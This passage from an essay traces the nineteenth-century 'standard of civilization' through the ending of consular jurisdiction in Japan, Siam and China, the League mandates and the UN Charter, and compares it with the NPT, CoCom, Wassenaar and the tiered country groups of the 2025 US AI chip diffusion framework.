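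Some politicians in London saw what was wrong with this. Earl Grey, a former colonial secretary, asked the House of Lords to imagine that only French authorities could punish Frenchmen in England, and that France had no court there. He said London would not be safe from plunder for twenty-four hours.

The Japanese government first tried persuasion, sending a mission under Iwakura Tomomi in December 1871 to explain its wish for new treaties. Lai recounts that the American secretary of state was sympathetic but did nothing. European governments replied that their most-favoured-nation clauses would entitle them to anything new Japan gave the Americans, and that they would keep their old privileges as well.

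In Berlin the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, told the visitors that great powers used the law of nations when it helped them and preferred force when it did not. Lai treats this visit as a milestone in how Japanese leaders understood international law. They had thought of it as a form of justice that all nations shared, and they came to see it as a set of technical rules that a skilful government could use to its advantage.

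Japan also rebuilt its legal system. Gustave Boissonade, a French jurist working for the government, drafted a penal code that took effect in 1882. The government issued a constitution modeled on Prussia's in 1889 and worked on civil and commercial codes throughout these years.

The treaty powers wanted more than new codes, and in 1886 and 1887 the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, negotiated a plan under which foreign judges would form the majority in cases involving foreigners. Japan would also send its new codes to the powers so they could check them against Western principles. Boissonade himself objected that the plan would let a foreigner sue a Japanese defendant before foreign judges, whereas under the existing system the defendant at least faced a Japanese court. Public protest forced the government to drop the plan, and Inoue resigned. His successor, Okuma Shigenobu, offered to put foreign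 judges only on the highest court. In 1889 a nationalist threw a bomb at Okuma, who lost a leg, and the government dropped that plan too.

On 16 July 1894 Britain signed a treaty with Japan that involved no foreign judges. The consular courts would stay open for at least five more years and then close, and Japan agreed not to bring the treaty into force until its remaining legal codes were in operation. The civil code took effect in 1898 and the treaty in 1899. The other powers signed similar treaties over the next few years. This is roughly the order one would expect if the standard was a genuine rule. But Britain also had a new reason to want Japan's friendship, because Russia had begun building a railway to the Pacific in 1891.

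Japan declared war on China about two weeks after the British treaty, so its victory cannot explain why Britain signed. The victory does help explain why Western lawyers accepted the result so readily. Lai shows how carefully Japan prepared its case. Its army and navy took legal advisers to the war, and the advisers later published accounts in French, English and German that contrasted Japan's respect for the laws of war with China's violations.

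In November 1894 Japanese troops massacred Chinese civilians at Port Arthur. Thomas Holland, a professor of international law at Oxford, described four days of killing "in cold blood" whose victims included women and children. He nonetheless concluded that, apart from this outburst, Japan had behaved in a way worthy of "the most civilized nations of Western Europe". In his view Japan already belonged to the family of nations "on probation", while China was only a candidate. Japan would probably not have qualified on that record if the standard had been strict.

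Lai also suggests that if Japan had lost the war or fought it badly, the powers might have cancelled the new treaties. This is possible, since the five-year delay gave them time to reconsider, but nobody can test it.

Victory over Russia in 1905 raised Japan's standing again. Hsieh, in *The Discipline of International Law in Republican China and Contemporary Taiwan*, says that this victory and the end of consular courts together made Japan Asia's first "civilized nation". But the legal change came before the war, and in 1900 the United States Supreme Court had already called Japan "the last state admitted into the rank of civilized nations". Beating Russia showed that Japan was a great power, but Japan still had to wait for the treaties of the 1890s to expire in 1911 before it could set its own tariffs.

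### Siam

Siam could not threaten Britain or France militarily, so it relied on reform and bargaining. Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, negotiated the 1855 treaty that put British subjects in Siam under the jurisdiction of their own consul. The burden on Siam grew as Britain took Burma and France took Indochina, because Burmese, Lao and Cambodian residents of Siam could then claim consular protection.

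King Chulalongkorn hired foreign lawyers to deal with this. In 1892 he appointed as his general adviser Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian jurist who had founded a leading journal of international law with John Westlake. Siam set up a ministry of justice and, in 1897, a law school. A French jurist, Georges Padoux, led the drafting of the criminal code that Siam issued in 1908.

The powers gave up their rights in stages, and Siam gave up land in return for the early concessions. In 1907 it ceded three provinces of what is now western Cambodia to France, which agreed to let Siamese courts try its Asian subjects. In 1909 it transferred its rights over four Malay states to Britain. In exchange, Britain placed its subjects under Siamese courts, where European legal advisers at first took part in their cases. A British consul could still move some cases to his own court, but he lost this power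 in each area of law once Siam had issued a code for it.

These terms were the closest any of the four states came to getting a proper procedure. Siam knew which codes it had to write, and each one it finished removed a particular consular power. But it had to hand over territory before it got such clear conditions.

Siam joined the Allies in the First World War in 1917, which gave it a seat at the peace conference and a chance to ask for new treaties. The United States agreed to one in 1920 and asked for no land in return. It kept only a right to take over court cases until five years after Siam had issued the last of its legal codes. Francis Sayre, a Harvard law professor and President Wilson's son-in-law, then toured European capitals on Siam's behalf and secured similar treaties. Siam completed its main codes in 1935 and negotiated away the remaining special rights in 1937 and 1938.

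### China

British officials refused to accept Chinese courts long before any treaty allowed them to. *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in China* traces the refusal to 1784, when a gun fired aboard the British ship *Lady Hughes* killed a Chinese subject near Canton. The British handed over the gunner, and the Chinese authorities executed him. In nearly every later case of this kind, the British surrendered nobody. The trade regulations of 1843 made this practice a treaty right.

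Westerners justified the arrangement largely by the harshness of Chinese punishments, but English law had not been much milder. The jurist William Blackstone counted 160 capital offences in England in 1769, and a person could hang there for stealing mail until 1835.

Britain first promised to give up extraterritoriality in China in a 1902 commercial treaty. It would do so once it was satisfied that China's laws, the way China administered them and "other considerations" justified it. Britain alone would judge whether China had met these conditions, and "other considerations" could have covered anything.

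The Qing government took the offer seriously and in 1904 set up a commission to write new codes, under the British-trained lawyer Wu Tingfang and the legal scholar Shen Jiaben. It also banned the use of torture to get confessions. But the new laws had little effect in much of the country, and the dynasty fell in 1912. Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the new republic, promised that it would meet a civilized country's obligations in order to "obtain the rights of a civilized state". Hsieh notes that the republic even confirmed the old treaties, which it considered unfair, to win recognition.

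China then asked for its jurisdiction back at one conference after another. In Paris in 1919, it offered to finish five codes by 1924 and to open new courts wherever foreigners lived. The Allied leaders acknowledged informally that the complaint was fair and told China to take it to the League of Nations. In Washington in 1922, the Chinese jurist Wang Chonghui pointed to China's progress, and the powers agreed to send a commission to investigate. The commission did not meet until 1926. While it sat, the United States took the position that it would decide nothing until the commission had finished its work, according to a U.S. State Department telegram.

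The commission had members from thirteen countries, including China. It reported in September 1926 that parliament had properly enacted few of China's laws, that the country had no civil, commercial or bankruptcy code, that it had too few modern courts, and that its prisons were poor. It advised the powers to keep extraterritoriality until China had made substantial further reforms.

Much of this criticism was fair, since rival armies controlled different parts of China in 1926 and the government in Peking could not enforce its own laws. But Western governments had shifted their complaints from cruelty to weak central government and the way China passed its statutes. In a later note, reprinted in *Directory and Chronicle* (1936), the United States called for "a system of known law and an independent judiciary". This demand was reasonable, but it left the United States to decide when China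 had met it.

The foreign courts, meanwhile, were setting a poor example. Wang's *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties* describes a series of police raids on gambling dens in Shanghai in 1929. A Chinese court sentenced about 160 Chinese defendants to fines or up to fifty days in prison. The British court only bound over most of the British gamblers to stay away from such places, and had to use a law from the reign of Henry VIII to do it. The Spanish consul let the Spanish gamblers go with a caution. Two Russians, whose government had given up extraterritoriality in 1924, each got fifty days in prison and a fine.

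China's Nationalist government filled most of the gaps that the commission had found. It issued civil, criminal and commercial codes between 1928 and 1935 and increased the number of modern courts from 139 in 1926 to 406 in 1937. One Chinese scholar estimated that 95 per cent of the civil code came from German and Swiss models. The government announced that extraterritoriality would end in 1930, but the powers refused. Negotiations continued into 1931 but stalled after Japan invaded Manchuria.

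Britain and the United States finally gave up their rights on 11 January 1943, on their own initiative. China was exceptionally weak, but it was an ally against Japan, and the two governments wanted to keep it in the war, strengthen the Nationalists against the Communists and secure its cooperation after the war. They also lost little by the concession, because Japanese troops occupied much of the territory where the consular courts had operated.

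*Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in China* gives China's legal reforms part of the credit. The reforms probably made it easier for Western governments to let Chinese judges try their citizens, but most of the codes had been in force for years before those governments agreed to it. Soon afterward, the United States also obtained a broad exemption from local law for its soldiers.

### What decided the outcome

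Reform mattered most in Japan and Siam, where the treaties tied the end of consular jurisdiction to particular codes. It mattered less in the Ottoman Empire and China. The Ottomans had French-style codes for more than half a century but gained nothing from them until a Turkish army won a war. China's codes were ready in the mid-1930s, and consular jurisdiction there ended after it entered an alliance.

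Military strength does not explain the results either. Siam had very little, and China regained jurisdiction over foreigners while much of the country was under occupation. In all four cases, conceding served the powers' own interests. Britain wanted a friend in East Asia in 1894, the Malay states in 1909, and China to keep fighting in 1943. The Allies at Lausanne wanted to avoid another war. Reform helped governments justify concessions they were ready to make, but it rarely determined when they made them.

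Hawaii shows how quickly a state could gain recognition when it suited the powers. Its rulers had adopted Christianity, and in 1846 Britain and France recognized the kingdom's full sovereign rights by treaty, though its institutions were much newer and smaller than those of the Ottoman Empire, China and Siam. The United States nonetheless annexed Hawaii in 1898.

Lai explains the gap between Japan and China differently, arguing that Japan learned to use the language of civilization while China hardly noticed that it mattered. Before 1895 China had no law schools and no professional international lawyers, so almost nobody there could respond in a European language to Japan's account of the war. This helps to explain the 1890s but not the next half-century, when China had excellent lawyers. Wang Chonghui argued its case in Washington and also served as a judge on the Permanent Court of International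 Justice, the League-era world court, yet China waited another two decades.

Chinese officials at the time also disagreed about this. One diplomat wrote in his journal in 1891 that right would not prevail without might. In 1901, a writer in a Chinese journal replied to such complaints that international law was like a warship, and that a country that lost a battle through bad seamanship should not blame the ship. Japan's success partly supports the second writer, but Japan had also built warships.

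The four histories therefore fit Koskenniemi's view better than Gong's on timing. If meeting Gong's requirements had been enough, China would have qualified before 1943 and Turkey no earlier than 1926. Gong's account is stronger on what the powers asked for. They consistently wanted European-style codes and trained judges, and all four states adopted them.

### Japan after its admission

Japan was one of the five leading powers at the Paris peace conference of 1919. Its delegates asked for a clause on racial equality in the Covenant of the League of Nations. Their first draft would have barred member states from discriminating by race or nationality against foreigners from other member states. After objections, they proposed a milder sentence for the preamble, which endorsed "the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals" and did not mention race.

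On 11 April 1919, eleven of the seventeen delegates present on the commission drafting the League of Nations Covenant voted for Japan's racial equality proposal, including those of France, Italy and China. President Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that the proposal had failed because some members objected strongly and the decision had to be unanimous. Yet the same commission had chosen Geneva as the League's seat by a majority vote.

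The strongest opposition came from Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, who feared for his country's ban on non-white immigration. No change to Japan's courts or legal codes could have met that objection. The British delegation backed Hughes, and Wilson knew that the clause would be unpopular in the western United States. Japan lost no legal rights and took a permanent seat on the League's Council. But although it had met every requirement of the standard of civilization, governments that accepted it as a great power still would not endorse a general statement that nations were equal.

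Japan did not support equality consistently. In the same weeks, its police and soldiers were violently suppressing a mass independence movement in Korea. Japan had begun to use the powers' methods there in 1876, when it sent warships and obtained a treaty that gave Japanese residents consular courts without giving Koreans the same right in Japan. The treaty also declared Korea independent, which served Japan's aim of detaching it from China.

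Japanese writers justified Japan's expansion in the terms that Europeans had used about Japan. Fukuzawa Yukichi, the country's best-known advocate of westernization, wrote in 1875 that the world regarded Japan, China and Turkey alike as half-civilized. In 1894 he called the war with China, which was largely about control of Korea, a struggle "between civilization and barbarism". Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905. When the Korean emperor sent envoys to the Hague peace conference of 1907 to protest, the conference would not admit them, because Japan now ran Korea's foreign relations. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and closed the Western consular courts there.

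Japan treated China much the same way. A treaty of 1871 gave each country consular jurisdiction over its own people in the other. After defeating China in 1895, Japan kept this right in China and ended China's right in Japan. By 1926 foreign states ran 120 consular courts in China. Japan ran 35, more than any other power and nine more than Britain. It also had a member on the commission that examined Chinese law that year and advised that China was not yet ready to try foreigners.

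## How the doctrine was rejected and where conditional membership survived

The League Covenant of 1919 omitted Japan's proposed clause on equality but contained a new version of the standard of civilization. Article 22 dealt with the territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost in the war. It described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their welfare "a sacred trust of civilisation". "Advanced nations" would govern them on the League's behalf under mandates.

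The drafters sorted these territories by stage of development. Former Ottoman lands such as Iraq and Syria received provisional recognition as independent nations, with a mandatory power to advise them. In most of Germany's African colonies, the mandatory governed directly but had to suppress the slave trade and let all League members trade on equal terms. A mandatory could run South West Africa or a Pacific island as part of its own territory. Only the first group had any claim to be heard in the choice of mandatory, and the claim was weak. Syrians told an American commission in 1919 that they did not want France as their mandatory, but France still received the mandate.

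The mandates improved on the old doctrine in one respect, because the League eventually wrote the conditions down. In 1931 its commission on mandates listed what a territory had to show before its mandate could end: a settled government that could defend the country, keep order and pay its own way, and laws and courts that gave equal justice to all. China had never received such a list. Iraq was the only territory to pass this test, and the League admitted it in 1932. Even with written criteria, the result depended heavily on what the supervising power wanted. The commission had doubts about Iraq, but Britain, the mandatory, wanted to leave and had already secured its air bases by treaty, so Britain accepted moral responsibility for Iraq's conduct. Ten months after Iraq's admission, Iraqi troops massacred Assyrian Christians at Simele.

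The UN Charter of 1945 declared the sovereign equality of all its members in Article 2(1), though it also gave five of them permanent seats and a veto on the Security Council. New members still had to qualify under Article 4, which admits "peace-loving" states that are able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations, as judged by existing members. But in 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that a member could not make its vote on admission depend on any condition outside that article. Britain's 1902 promise to China, which referred to "other considerations", would have failed this rule.

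The Charter left colonial rule in place, and its chapter on colonies repeated the phrase "sacred trust". The General Assembly did not break with the doctrine until 1960, when it declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Eighty-nine states voted for the declaration, none voted against it, and nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States. The old doctrine had required a people to show that it could govern itself before it became sovereign, and the declaration put sovereignty first. Buzan (2010), in *Culture and international society*, describes decolonization as the end of two-tier international society, because independence and legal equality became almost unconditional.

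### "Civilized nations" in the Court's Statute

The old vocabulary survives in the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which is part of the Charter. Article 38(1)(c) lists "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations" among the sources of law, a phrase the drafters of 1945 copied from the statute of the League's court. The provision lets judges draw on principles common to domestic legal systems, such as the rule that nobody may be judge in their own suit, when treaties and custom do not settle a question.

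Verfassungsblog (2020) recounts that a report to the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, acknowledged that the phrase "civilized nations" was meant to exclude the legal systems of countries considered uncivilized, so that the search for common principles would cover only the major Western systems. The report treated this as irrelevant to present-day law. That is true of the exclusion, but principles that lawyers derived from a few European codes are no more representative now that people have stopped using the word "civilized".

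The International Law Commission's members agreed that the term "civilized nations" was anachronistic and should be dropped. The Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) instead requires a general principle to be "recognized by the community of nations", a phrase taken from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Oyarzábal (2025), in *General principles of law*, explained that the drafters had also considered "community of States" and "principal legal systems of the world", and that any survey of national laws should be as wide and representative as possible. Brazil, in comments to the United Nations, welcomed the end of "civilized nations" but objected that the new phrase might let international organizations help create principles that ought to come from national law. The Commission nonetheless adopted the conclusion at its 2026 session.

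The Statute's wording has still not changed, because an amendment would need ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Lawyers instead read the words as if they meant all nations. The debate is now about who may contribute to general principles, and nobody in it defends the idea that some states are uncivilized.

### Three accounts of the standard's return

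Fidler thinks lawyers were too quick to treat the phrase "standard of civilization" as obsolete. He and other scholars argue that the standard came back in other forms after the Cold War, though they mean different things by it.

Donnelly (1998), in *Human Rights*, argued that internationally recognized human rights had become very much like a new standard of civilization. His test is whether a government's treatment of its own people affects its standing among other states. By that test, apartheid South Africa fell below the standard even though it had modern courts, a diplomatic service and a commercial code familiar to Europeans. Donnelly meant the comparison to defend human rights against sceptics. He thought full membership in international society should depend partly on decent government, and that the nineteenth-century powers had abused this sound idea.

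Unlike the old standard, human rights treaties also bind the countries that promoted them. A French prisoner, for example, can take France to the European Court of Human Rights. In practice, powerful countries still have more freedom to opt out. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and this has not affected its legal standing.

Fidler's test requires that Western values serve as the rallying point for global action and that somebody use them to judge the performance and legitimacy of supposedly backward countries. He found both in the international law of the 1990s, pointing to free-trade rules, protection for foreign investors, campaigns against corruption and the growing view that only democratic governments were legitimate. In particular, he compared the capitulations to structural adjustment, the economic reforms that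 lenders such as the International Monetary Fund require in return for loans. Both opened local markets and rewrote commercial law on a Western model.

He considered the new standard more intrusive than the old one in one respect. The treaty powers mostly did not care how a government treated its own subjects, whereas human rights law protects everyone in the country, and trade reform changes conditions for local merchants as well as foreign ones.

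Fidler does not think greed alone explains either version. He argues that states with no common government and very different cultures need some shared rules before they can deal with one another, and that the most powerful states get to write them. This is plausible, but it makes a standard of civilization nearly inevitable, and his test for one is correspondingly easy to meet. The test does not require any particular consequence for a country that fails the standard. A critical report on corruption in Kenya would satisfy the second part, although all Kenya might lose is some investors. Fidler challenged his critics to explain how today's liberal dominance differs from what happened in the nineteenth century. One difference is that a country that rejects the whole programme today still keeps jurisdiction over foreigners and control of its tariffs.

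He also discusses a stricter version. The legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury had noticed that some liberal theorists divided the world into two zones, with liberal states practising "a higher degree of legal civilization" and admitting others once they qualified. If governments adopted that scheme as law, the standard itself would be back. Ian Clark, a scholar of international relations, describes something similar in practice, arguing that the liberal principles that had kept states out of the Western order during the Cold War afterwards became the terms of admission to its inner circle.

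Buzan's *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* (2014) assigns the standard two political functions, controlling entry to international society and justifying colonial rule. The candidates for a new standard are human rights, democracy, capitalism and possibly environmental protection, and each would count as one if powerful states used it to decide which states could join. Buzan also links the colonial duty to raise "less advanced" peoples to the later duty to give aid to "less developed" ones.

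His mechanism is conditionality, which makes access to something depend on how a state behaves. His 2010 article mentions diplomatic recognition, aid, loans, markets, weapons and membership of clubs such as NATO and the World Trade Organization. This is part of a deliberately one-sided account in which the West remakes the world. He set beside it another account that emphasizes exchange between civilizations, so the first is not quite his own verdict. Still, it is the most useful of the three accounts for judging export controls, because under it, states can be legally equal and still be sorted by what others will let them have.

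### Whether consent makes the difference

An obvious reply to all three is that conditions of membership are different when a state accepts them freely. The European Union requires candidates to have stable democratic institutions, the rule of law, protection for minorities and a working market economy, which looks much like Gong's list. But Norway negotiated terms of entry and then rejected them in referendums in 1972 and 1994, and no member state responded by demanding that its citizens in Norway be tried by their own consuls. Siam was not free to refuse when Britain demanded consular jurisdiction over British subjects there in 1855.

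The reply is largely right about legal standing but less convincing about who writes the rules. In *From metropolis to microcosmos*, Nicolaïdis, Vergerio and colleagues (2014) judged the EU by two features of the old standard. The first is agency denial, which means shaping standards for others without their participation. The second is hierarchy, meaning how far Europe's view of itself as the centre still governs the way it enforces those standards. They concluded that Europeans had only partly overcome their colonial impulses. Norway's position illustrates agency denial, because it must adopt a large share of EU legislation to keep its access to the single market but has no vote on any of it.

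Consent also comes in degrees, and how much a signature proves depends on what the state would have had left if it had refused. Asian governments signed every one of the unequal treaties, including Japan's treaties of 1858. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is now void if one party obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Developing countries wanted the same rule for economic pressure, but they got a separate declaration that condemns such pressure without voiding the treaties it produces. So a government that accepts a lender's conditions three weeks before it runs out of foreign currency has validly consented, although it would be odd to call the choice free.

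### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States have also ranked one another for access to dangerous technology, most famously in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party must renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

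The United States and the Soviet Union chose these classes and wrote the main drafts. But they negotiated the text in a Geneva committee that included countries without nuclear weapons, some of which, notably Mexico, won stronger commitments in return. The General Assembly then endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Each state decided for itself whether to join. Japan signed in 1970 but did not ratify until 1976, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

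The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave non-nuclear states some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, which for many was its main attraction. Article IV recognizes their right to civil nuclear technology and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and this promise has been the least well kept. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons.

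Völkerrechtsblog's article reports developing countries' complaint that the treaty locked in an existing hierarchy while appearing to apply to everyone. It adds that the five sit permanently on the agency's governing board and have no equivalent duty to open their arsenals to inspection. The complaint is fair, but the treaty is an awkward comparison with the standard of civilization. It classifies countries by a date rather than by a judgement of their courts or customs, so no reform can change a country's class. A party can only stay in its class or withdraw on three months' notice.

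India gained access to nuclear trade through a bargain outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose classes of membership were fixed. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, and the main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten controls on their sales. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual requirement that a buyer put all its nuclear facilities under inspection. India had offered to open its civilian facilities and promised to continue its halt on testing, but the timing owed more to the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner and lobbied hard for the exemption.

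### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was more like the chip rules. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and ran it from Paris until 1994. It had no founding treaty and kept its proceedings confidential. By the end its seventeen members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods, and each government enforced the lists through its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland needed the consent of all the others.

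CoCom's members consented to its controls, though under some pressure, because a 1951 American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The target countries did not consent and got nothing in return. CoCom's purpose was to keep them behind, and its members did not pretend that it was for the target countries' benefit.

Countries could still change position. CoCom at first treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union, but by the mid-1980s it treated China more leniently because the West now saw it as a counterweight to Moscow. China had met no published test in between. Hungary's case was more like qualification. After its Communist government fell, it set up controls to stop imported technology from leaking to the Soviet Union, and in 1992 CoCom took it off the list of restricted destinations. The United States similarly offered neutral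 states such as Switzerland and Finland the easier licensing that CoCom members enjoyed if they ran comparable controls. A country's move up depended on its alignment with the suppliers and its ability to prevent diversion, both as judged by the suppliers.

Washington also kept ranking countries unilaterally after CoCom closed. In 1995 it divided the world into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers. Western Europe and Japan were in the first tier and faced almost no limits. Most of Latin America and much of South-East Asia were in the second, and China, India, Russia and most of the Middle East were in the third. Countries in the fourth faced a near-total embargo. The government had to raise the thresholds repeatedly as ordinary computers exceeded them, and in 2001 it merged the second tier into the first. None of the countries had negotiated its tier. This is the nearest precedent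 for the 2025 rule, but it attracted far less talk of hierarchy, probably because the restricted machines were fewer and mattered less to an ordinary economy.

CoCom's multilateral successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, Poland and Hungary. India became the forty-second member in 2017. The arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Its members declare that they do not aim it at any state or group of states, so formally it has no lower class of states. They publish their control lists and review them regularly. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, and members cannot veto one another's sales as they could under CoCom.

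To join the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, a state must still produce or export relevant goods, run effective export controls, follow the main non-proliferation agreements and be accepted by every existing member. China has never been a member. Outsiders can read the control lists and see which purchases will need a licence, which CoCom's targets could not count on being able to do. But they have no say in what the lists contain, and no member is obliged to sell to them.

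Writing in Völkerrechtsblog, Kumar uses the change from CoCom to Wassenaar to argue that export controls can become more inclusive without abolishing hierarchy. More states took part, and those affected could see the basis for the controls. This is a reasonable reading, but he also records a drawback of the wider membership. Members decide by consensus, and Russia has effectively blocked new controls on emerging technologies, including advanced semiconductors, since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States has responded by acting alone and by seeking parallel measures from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, an approach some analysts call "Wassenaar-minus-one".

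## How the 2025 AI diffusion framework sorted countries

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration dropped enforcement just before that deadline, so companies never had to obey the rule's limits. The text still matters because it assigned every country to a group, explained why, and set numerical limits on what most countries could buy.

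The rule grew out of a negotiation with a single company. In 2023 BIS extended its chip controls beyond China to several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that the Emirati company G42 then needed months of talks to get Nvidia chips. In exchange, it gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. American officials liked the outcome but could not repeat the process for every buyer, so they wrote standard terms.

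### A licence requirement for every country

Under the framework, a company needed a licence or a standing exception to send an advanced AI chip to any country, or to pass one to a new owner within a country. BIS identified these chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which it calculated as follows:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

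The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. It multiplies by bit length because a chip can usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, the rule's main threshold. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,830. A lower threshold of 1,600 applied to chips with high performance for their area, so that a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by selling one powerful chip as several smaller ones.

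BIS gave three reasons for covering the whole world. The first was the risk of diversion. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not buy at home, and BIS wrote that "there is risk even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country. The second reason favoured exports. BIS expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would miss, so the world would lose much of the benefit if those companies could not get chips in large quantities. The third was that the United States had to keep its lead in AI, and its own companies might need to build large data centres abroad to do so.

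BIS also wanted to slow the spread of the strongest models so that governments could study each generation before it reached everyone. If diversion had been the only concern, a well-guarded data centre in Warsaw should have been acceptable at any size. But BIS also wanted to keep the largest clusters of chips in a small set of countries, and it wrote that the others would be able to develop any model "short of the frontier". A Polish company could therefore face a limit because of its location, however well it guarded its chips.

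### The three groups

The rule itself listed "destinations", and commentators supplied the names Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in Tier 1 could buy as many chips as they liked for use there. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.
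- **Tier 3** was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS left its existing controls on them in place, with a presumption that it would deny any licence. It reasoned that their armed forces and intelligence services could benefit from even small numbers of chips.
- **Tier 2** was everyone else.

A company's treatment depended on where it or its parent was headquartered, as well as where it operated. A Chinese company's office in Tokyo faced the same presumption of denial as its headquarters in Shanghai, and an Indian company's subsidiary in Frankfurt could not use the exception open to German companies there.

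Using the arms-embargo list for Tier 3 was simple, but the United States had not drawn up that list with AI in mind. It included Haiti and the Central African Republic, which nobody regarded as rivals in advanced computing. Tier 2 was odder still, because BIS defined it only as the countries in neither of the other tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that Tier 2 put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland together with Yemen.

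### The criteria for the top group

BIS stated two criteria for Tier 1. The government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. In its discussion of model weights, BIS described the second criterion for the same list differently, as an ecosystem that would encourage uses with significant economic benefits. A country could easily meet one version of this criterion without meeting the other.

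The rule did not explain how BIS had applied either criterion. It contained no findings about any country, no score and no minimum standard. It gave governments no procedure for applying to join the list.

The omissions are hard to explain from the text. Tier 2 included Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all strong supporters of American security policy in Europe, as well as Greece and Portugal, a founding member of NATO. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27 were outside Tier 1. Portugal was placed below Spain even though the same EU regulation governs both countries' exports of sensitive technology. National authorities issue the licences and enforce the regulation, so BIS may have judged that some did this better than others, but it did not say so.

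BIS also had an existing list of trusted countries, which it used for its broadest general licence exception. That list included Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal, Greece, Switzerland and India. For AI chips, the framework replaced it with a shorter list and did not explain why these countries were left out.

Commentators filled the gap with their own criteria. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 partners as allies that had explicitly aligned their China policies with Washington's. This description fits Japan and Australia well but does not explain why Lithuania was left out, since it had let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name in 2021 and endured Chinese trade retaliation as a result.

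Harithas sorts the partners into members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, close Western allies, and countries that matter to the chip industry. He infers that Washington also applied an unstated "secondary filter" because it wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement closely resembled its own. He thinks Washington considered some friendly countries in Eastern Europe and South-East Asia diversion risks. He suggests political reasons for leaving out other countries, such as India's history of nonalignment, Switzerland's neutrality, and the Gulf states' position outside Western intelligence sharing.

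This account is more plausible, partly because it does not rely on a single principle. The controls would have been hard to run without the chip industries of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. The United States also ranked Taiwan above Poland, even though it does not recognize Taiwan as a state. But an explanation that relies on several filters is of little practical use to a government that wants to move up a tier. A Polish minister who read the rule in January 2025 could learn that Poland had fallen short, but not whether the reason was its customs service, its technology industry or something else.

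### The routes to more chips

A buyer in a Tier 2 country had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit. The conversions into H100s are approximate.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any one buyer outside Tier 3 | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| Country allocation | All ordinary licence applicants in a country together | 790 million for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
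| Higher allocation | The same applicants, if their government had given assurances | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025–27 | Up to 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company based in Tier 1 | A share of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company |

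**Small orders** needed no licence. The buyer had to certify that it was within its yearly limit, and the seller had to ship directly to the buyer and send BIS a copy of the certificate. These chips did not count against the country's allocation, so a university that wanted a few hundred would have been little affected by the framework. BIS made further exceptions for private companies that assembled or stored chips for customers elsewhere, and for chips not meant for data centres, such as gaming chips.

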